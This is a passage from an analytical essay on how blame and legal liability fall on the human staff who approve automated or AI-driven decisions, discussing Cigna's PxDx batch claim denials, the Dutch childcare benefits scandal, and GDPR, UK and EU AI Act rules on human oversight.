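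People can also shift blame from an AI system to someone who isn't an employee, such as the system's user or the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 199 mock jurors, 36 per cent of whom assigned some fault to a generative AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that the system couldn't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Depending on how the researchers counted, blame moved from the AI to its user or the victim in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI. Similarly, if the public can't blame the benefits model, some people may blame the family for not filling in its forms carefully enough.

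### Assigned blame and deserved blame

These experiments can't settle whether an approver deserves blame. A moral crumple zone can exist only if the public can blame someone wrongly. Elish's claim about unfairness therefore depends on a standard other than public opinion, such as whether the person had enough control and knowledge.

The lending experiments show how easily people can confuse the two questions. Nyilasy and colleagues say that participants should have split the responsibility evenly, since they had no reason to blame either team member. But if an AI system can't be responsible for anything, half of the responsibility shouldn't go to it. One could also argue that the human member bears any blame the team deserves, which would make a score of 65 too low, or that she deserves none until somebody shows that she did something wrong, which would make it too high.

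Surveys can still test some of what philosophers say. When a philosopher supports a theory by claiming that almost everyone would blame a certain person, researchers can check whether that is true. If it isn't, the theory loses that support, although there might be better arguments for it.

The findings also affect what an employer owes its approvers. Suppose the agency's director knows that the public will blame whoever signed. If she gives the officers a role in which they can't find mistakes, she exposes them to foreseeable, undeserved blame. She can't justify this by saying that a careful inquiry would clear them, because they may lose their reputations before it begins. Some may not defend themselves. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights, and the lending participants were quite ready to accept responsibility without evidence.

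It is plausible that officers who feel responsible will check more carefully, as the director might also hope, but none of the three main studies tested this. Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility only after the last crash. The group that felt least responsible had also made the best decisions, because the AI left them only the correct action, so we cannot infer from their success whether they would have noticed a mistake.

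Even if feeling responsible does improve checking, an agency could produce that feeling without giving its officers any real control. In the drone experiment, people felt about as responsible with two options as with six. An agency could add a button marked "refer for further review" and send every referred file straight back to the queue. Its officers might then feel answerable for decisions they still couldn't change. Faas and colleagues reject such pseudo-choices. To find out whether its officers are really checking, the agency could put files with known errors into the queue, give some officers more time and better information than others, and count how many errors each group catches.

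## Who answers in institutions and in law

The American health insurer Cigna and the Dutch tax authority both used software to select payments to refuse or stop, and both had staff approve the results. Lawsuits and official inquiries have since revealed a good deal about the people who designed and ran these systems, but much less about the staff who gave approval.

### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023 ProPublica described a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, at the insurer Cigna. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, and his team had listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would cover for each illness. If a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for refusal. A medical director, a doctor working for Cigna, then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

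Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds over each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that the system speeds up payment for routine tests. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna said that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" and that nobody loses care because of it, since the review comes after treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically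 necessary.

A doctor who signs a batch of refusals without reading the files is in the same position as someone who approves an AI system's recommendations unread. Cigna's list of approved tests is much simpler than a model that learns, but that makes "the machine chose" an even worse excuse, because people at Cigna wrote the list and could predict exactly what it would rule out.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

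The following table sets out what ProPublica's reporting and the court documents reveal about each group.

| Who | What they did | What they knew | Could they have refused? | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muney's team | Designed the list and the batch refusals | That no doctor or nurse would review the claims | Yes, since the design was theirs | None known |
| Cigna's lawyers | Told executives that the idea was acceptable | Not recorded, though executives suspected a "legal gray zone" | Probably | None known |
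| Cigna's managers | Added tests to the list and counted each doctor's cases | How much money they would save, and that few patients would appeal | Yes | None known |
| Medical directors | Signed the refusals | That they had not opened the files | Not recorded | None known, apart from bad publicity |
| Cigna | Ran the system | What its managers and lawyers knew | Yes | Lawsuits and government inquiries |

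The managers' knowledge is the best documented. In 2014 they considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that Cigna would then refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, which would save about $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience", and they added the test. Another document includes an estimate that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PxDx refusal.

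Nobody has published how many of the refusals were wrong. Muney says the system only identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and this may be true of most of them. But if 95 per cent of patients never appeal, Cigna can't learn the error rate by counting successful appeals.

### What the doctors have to answer for

A medical director contributed more clearly to each refusal she signed than officer A did to stopping the family's payment. Each refusal needed only one doctor's signature, so hers passes even the but-for test unless a colleague would have signed the same batch in her place. In that case, hers still passes the NESS test because she was the one who signed.

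It is harder to say whether she knew enough to be blameworthy. Without opening van Terheyden's file, she couldn't have known that his test was justified. But she knew she hadn't opened any of the files, and a doctor could easily foresee that a list of approved tests would sometimes be wrong about a patient.

The complicity account avoids some of this difficulty, depending on what we think Cigna did wrong. If the wrong was refusing justified claims, a doctor knowingly took part in it only if she knew the list contained mistakes. If the wrong was telling patients that a doctor had judged their case when none had, she took part in it every time she signed, even when the refusal was medically correct.

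She is also strictly answerable for any wrong refusal she signed, because she caused it and her job was to guard against such refusals. Van Terheyden could reasonably ask her why she thought his test was unnecessary, and she would have had no medical answer.

It is unclear what the doctor would have risked by refusing to sign, because the public record contains no example of a doctor who refused a PxDx batch. The closest evidence is an interview with Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). Day handled a different kind of case, in which a nurse had already recommended a refusal or was unsure. Cigna's monthly spreadsheet allotted four minutes to a request for approval before treatment. Day took longer because she kept finding mistakes. In one file the nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's,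 and in another the wrong body part.

In October 2020 Cigna told Day to raise her productivity score to at least 70 per cent or risk dismissal. She asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions and says nobody would tell her. She took months of leave for depression and retired in 2022. Cigna calls her a disgruntled former employee, says it forbids rubber-stamping, and denies tying pay to refusals or speed. But her manager had written in an email that the number of cases a doctor completed was a factor in raises, bonuses and share awards.

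If the doctors who signed PxDx batches faced similar pressure, they have a partial excuse, but a weaker one than Day would have had. Day was trying to review her cases and had to choose between speed and accuracy. A doctor with 1.2 seconds for each claim can't have thought she was reviewing it.

### Where the Cigna litigation stands

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They named two Cigna companies but no doctors as defendants, and included fifty "Does", placeholders for people they might name later.

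Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated its algorithm. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd held that Cigna couldn't read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

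At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. It also went partly in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer testified in writing that three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx, and they offered no evidence to contradict her. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. He let other plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had broken its duty to act in its members' interests and had violated California's law on unfair competition.

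Another plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August 2026, leaving two. Later that month, the two sides proposed a new timetable in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under it, the plaintiffs would ask in October for permission to represent other patients as a class, and written arguments on that request would end in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

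If the California plaintiffs win, the court could order Cigna to change how it handles claims without deciding whether any particular doctor had done wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay the childcare allowances it had given them. Many faced bills of tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

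From 2013 the authority used a risk model to score applications for the allowance. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being told why the scores were high. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used applicants' nationality as a risk factor, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

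The model didn't cause all the harm. In the best-known group of cases, officials suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped payments to hundreds of its customers. These families would have lost their money even without a model. The authority also followed an "all or nothing" rule, under which a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's allowance. Without that rule, a wrong risk score would have done much less damage.

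The country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld the rule for years. In October 2019 it held instead that the law allowed the authority to demand a proportionate sum.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the authority, had already written that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven cases and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow her advice. A few months later the National Ombudsman also criticised the authority's treatment of more than two hundred of these families and called for compensation.

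| Who | What they did | What they knew | Could they have refused? | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who ran the risk model | Used nationality to score applicants | Which factors the model used | Yes | Fines for the authority, not for them |
| Caseworkers | Reviewed the flagged applications, stopped payments and demanded money back | Not why the model had flagged a family | Unclear, because the main findings don't say how freely they could clear a file | No known penalty |
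| Senior managers | Continued after Palmen's warning | By 2017, that their own adviser thought the authority had acted wrongly | Yes | No criminal charges |
| Ministers | Demanded strict action on fraud and gave parliament incomplete information | Disputed | Yes | Resignations |
| Administrative judges | Upheld the "all or nothing" rule | How harshly it affected the parents before them | Yes, as they showed in 2019 | Public self-criticism |

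In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee said that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), examined a longer period and again found failures in all three branches of the state.

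Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019, and Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. Rutte won the election two months later and remained prime minister until 2024. Thompson's complaint about leaders who ritually "take responsibility" fits this well, although the inquiries continued after the government fell. The data protection authority, also a public body, fined the tax authority twice, taking public money both times: €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 for keeping an unlawful blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

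The public prosecution service decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation. It did not see enough indication that officials had committed the alleged offences, and the tax authority, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution.

### What the accounts say about the Dutch officials

Under the NESS test, a caseworker who stopped a family's payment contributed to the family's loss. So did the managers who kept the "all or nothing" rule and the judges who upheld it on appeal. The risk model contributed only in the cases it selected, and nobody has established how many of the wronged families were among them.

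Whether the caseworkers were to blame depends on facts the inquiries mostly left out. We don't know how long they typically spent on a file, how many flagged families they cleared, or what happened to them if they cleared too many. They also had an excuse that Cigna's doctors lacked, because the highest administrative court had repeatedly approved the rule they were applying. The rulings were a good excuse for believing the rule was lawful, but a weaker one for asking a family to repay €30,000 over a missing receipt, because the caseworkers could see for themselves that this was harsh.

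Her position is different if she never looked for evidence in the family's favour. She couldn't infer from the court's approval of the rule that a particular mother had failed to pay her share.

Under the complicity account, the senior managers are most to blame. After Palmen's memo, they couldn't plausibly deny having reason to think they were taking part in a wrong. An ordinary caseworker could deny it if she never saw the memo and had no other reason for doubt.

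On Kiener's account, by contrast, even a careful caseworker was answerable to the parents whose payments she wrongly stopped. Parents often received no clear explanation of what was missing from their files, which was itself a wrong. Caseworkers who didn't know why the model had flagged a family could give only part of the answer, and the people who ran the model had to supply the rest.

The two cases look rather different from Elish's crumple zones. Journalists named some of Cigna's doctors, but institutions faced the lawsuits and fines, and ministers resigned while caseworkers stayed anonymous. The approvers may have escaped some blame they deserved, and the people who designed the work escaped at least as much.

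### When a score is itself the decision

European data protection law gives people some protection against decisions made without a human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. It is based *solely* on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

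Such decisions are forbidden unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can also demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

An institution therefore has a reason to add a signature. If officer A really decides to stop the payment, the decision isn't based solely on automated processing, and the ban doesn't apply. But guidance that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 says an institution can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

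The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in 2023. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said its employees had reviewed the cases. The court decided that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that its methods were a trade secret and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision to refuse the loan.

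The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, would not have made a decision.

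This reasoning undermines the defence that an officer signed the decision. If a contractor scores the families and the benefits agency's three officers approve nearly every recommendation, the contractor's score might be the decision, regardless of what the officers wrote on their forms. The judgment concerned contracts and a separate company, so a court would have to extend it to cover a public agency, and extend it further if the agency ran its own model.

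The Court didn't say how much reliance is too much. A high approval rate alone can't settle this, so a judge would also need to know how many wrong recommendations the officers rejected.

An institution keeps most of its duties even when a human genuinely makes the decision. It must use accurate data, treat people fairly and be able to show that it does so. In another German case, *juris* (2024), a company sent advertising to a lawyer after he had objected to it, and blamed an employee who had failed to follow instructions. The Court of Justice held that the employee's failure wasn't enough to free the company from liability for the lawyer's loss.

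To escape Article 22, an institution has to show that officer A had the time, information and authority to decide. But showing this removes A's best excuses for approving a wrong recommendation. If the institution says instead that A couldn't have known better, it comes close to admitting that the software decided alone.

### The British rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which came into force in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

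Article 22C no longer forbids most such decisions, but it requires the organisation to tell people about them and let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

A British agency that lets software stop a payment on its own may be acting lawfully if it provides these safeguards. If three officers sign without reading, they have no meaningful involvement and the family keeps its rights under Article 22C. If one of them reads the file, the family loses these rights but can still use the ordinary appeals against benefit decisions. The family would be worst off if the agency wrongly recorded its officers' involvement as meaningful, because the family might never learn that it had the right to ask for a human.

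British courts also hold public decision-makers to a much older duty to inquire. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out plans to abolish its grammar schools. The House of Lords ruled the order unlawful because he had no adequate basis for finding that the council was acting unreasonably. Lord Diplock said a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

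The *Tameside* duty is useful because it applies however much software is involved. The right question for the benefits agency is whether the family is entitled to its payment, not whether the model gave it a high score. If the file contains a letter that answers this question and nobody opened it, the family has a strong argument that the agency didn't take reasonable steps.

But the standard isn't demanding. The authority decides how much to investigate, and courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. An agency might persuade a judge that a well-tested model and a quick check were enough for small payments. That would be much harder if the agency already knew that the model often misjudged families at shared addresses.

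In *Bridges* (2020), a case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal considered a related duty, the legal duty of public bodies to consider equality. South Wales Police had never satisfied themselves that their software wasn't biased by race or sex, but pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court held that this check did not discharge their duty, noting that people also make mistakes when identifying faces. A human check therefore doesn't excuse a public body from testing its software.

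A family that wins on any of these grounds can have the decision set aside. The case would be against the public body, because British law treats an official who exercises a department's powers as acting for the department. Officer A might have to explain what she did, but the judgment wouldn't be against her.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act differs from the GDPR because its main duties for high-risk systems apply even if a person makes the final decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. A provider can sometimes argue that its system isn't high-risk because it only prepares material for a human, but this exception never covers systems that profile people, such as a model that scores families for fraud.

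Two articles divide the work of human oversight:

- *Article 14* is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.
- *Article 26* applies to the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. It must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using the system to make decisions about them.

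The benefits agency is the deployer, and officer A is one of the people it must train and support. Article 26 does not make her personally liable for missing a mistake. If the agency gives her 96 seconds for each file, the agency is in breach, not her.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions the deployer takes *on the basis of* the system's output, so it still applies when a human signs off. In this respect the Act protects the family better than Article 22 of the GDPR does.

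These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. McClune (2026) writes in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027. McClune complains that the rules don't specify how to provide this oversight or who the human should be. At many companies, McClune adds, the overseer is usually someone who worked there before, such as a former senior employee who now works as a contractor, supervising the software that replaced her. The complaint about how to provide oversight is a little unfair, since Article 26 does specify what the overseer needs. But the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a file and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an agency could write impressive job descriptions and leave the quota unchanged.

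Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a benefits agency might face no fine.

The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. If PxDx is the simple list that Cigna describes, a similar system in Europe would probably fall outside the Act. It could still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers any automated processing of personal data.

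### Dividing liability between the institution and the approver

No court appears to have divided liability between an institution and the person who approved an AI system's recommendation on the institution's behalf. The Cigna order, the Dutch fines, *SCHUFA* and the Uber judgment don't do so.

This is partly because claimants seldom need such a division. In most legal systems an employer is liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, and the employer usually has more money. A family that can recover its whole loss from the agency gains little by also suing A.

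The employer may then want some of the money back from the employee, and countries differ on whether it can recover it. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), an English lorry driver carelessly reversed into his father, who worked with him. The employer had to compensate the father, and the House of Lords let it recover the money from the son. Under the Dutch civil code, an employee doesn't have to contribute unless she caused the damage intentionally or through deliberate recklessness. A Dutch caseworker who carelessly approved a wrong recommendation would therefore normally owe her employer nothing.

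The Dutch rule is much fairer to approvers. An agency that sets an impossible quota saves money on salaries, and the English rule could in principle let it make the staff who had to meet that quota pay for the resulting mistakes. An English court might not allow this if the quota, rather than the officer's carelessness, caused the mistake.

English law also allows people to sue officials personally for misfeasance in public office. The claimant must show that the official acted unlawfully in bad faith, for instance by knowing that she had no power to act as she did and that it would probably harm the claimant, or by being reckless about both. An officer who signs because she trusts the model falls far short of this standard, but a manager who continues reviews she knows are unlawful might meet it.

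The closest example of a court dividing fault between a person and an automated system's maker is a Florida jury verdict from August 2025. The case concerned a fatal crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had looked away from the road to find his phone. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla. But Tesla didn't employ the driver or set him a workload of three hundred cases a day, so the verdict is weak evidence of how a court would treat officer A.

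Legal scholars have proposed dividing liability more deliberately. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) describes four ways the law can go wrong after a harm involving AI. Nobody may be liable. The law may hold the wrong person liable, for example because she was the nearest human operator. Several people may be liable but all escape by blaming one another. Or they may all escape because bodies of law compete and each person relies on the most convenient one.

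They suggest presuming that each person involved is liable unless that person can prove they owed no duty of care. Each person's liability would also be partial, matching what they could do. Someone may have a duty to report a problem without a duty to solve it.

This last idea suits approvers well. Officer A can't change the quota or retrain the model, but she can report that she has no time to read the files. If she does, her liability should end there, and the manager who received her report should answer for what happens next. If she says nothing for three years, she has failed in a duty she could easily have carried out.

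The presumption is riskier. An approver clearly owes a duty of care, so she couldn't escape liability by proving otherwise, and she would have to hire a lawyer to argue that her share of the blame was small. Custers and colleagues acknowledge that their approach might discourage innovation and that courts would have to work out the details. Their approach might also discourage people from becoming approvers, unless the law made their employers pay, as the Dutch code usually does.
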